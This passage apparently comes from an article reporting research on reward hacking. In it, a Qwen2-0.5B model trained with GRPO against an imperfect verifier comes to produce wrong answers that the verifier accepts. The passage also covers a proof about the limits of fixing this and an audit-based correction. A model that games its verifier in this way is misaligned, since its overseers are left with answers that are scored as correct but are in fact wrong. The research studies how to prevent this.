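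They first trained Qwen2-0.5B on a mixture of 30% correct answers, 30% wrong answers that the verifier accepts and 40% wrong answers that it rejects. After 20 rounds of GRPO, averaged over five seeds, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the policy's answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct.

The verifier gave correct answers and accepted errors the same reward, so it did not favour the errors directly. But the same network parameters produce both, so an update that makes accepted answers more likely can raise the probability of one kind more than the other. Accepted errors also contribute to the gradient in proportion to how common they are, so an increase in them can lead to further increases. In a simpler simulated task, correctness rose throughout training when errors made up 10% of accepted answers at the start. At 30% it rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell from the beginning.

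Moya and colleagues also proved that no method using only the training record (prompts, answers, rewards and gradients) can be guaranteed to reduce the wrong answers a verifier accepts without also losing correct ones. Suppose the verifier accepts two answers, and only one is correct. The record would be identical if the other answer were the correct one, so an update that suppresses the wrong answer in one case would suppress the right answer in the other.

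The result applies to gradient regularisation, which increased the share of accepted errors in one of the simulated tasks. It is consistent with Ackermann and colleagues' success on GSM8K, where the exploit may have produced the steep rewards that their method avoids. SignCert-PO also depends on an assumption about which scores are likely to be wrong.

Moya and colleagues' own remedy audits some accepted answers for correctness. The program estimates the update direction that makes audited errors less likely, then removes any part that would change the overall acceptance rate. If the verifier accepts every correct answer, any probability taken from accepted errors must go to correct answers. In the digit task, correctness reached 97.2% when the program audited every accepted answer and 95.2% when it audited a quarter of them. These figures come from an exact check on test prompts, so the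 correction did prevent the exploit here. However, the model had only half a billion parameters, and the audits were always right, which is much harder to achieve when people judge essays.
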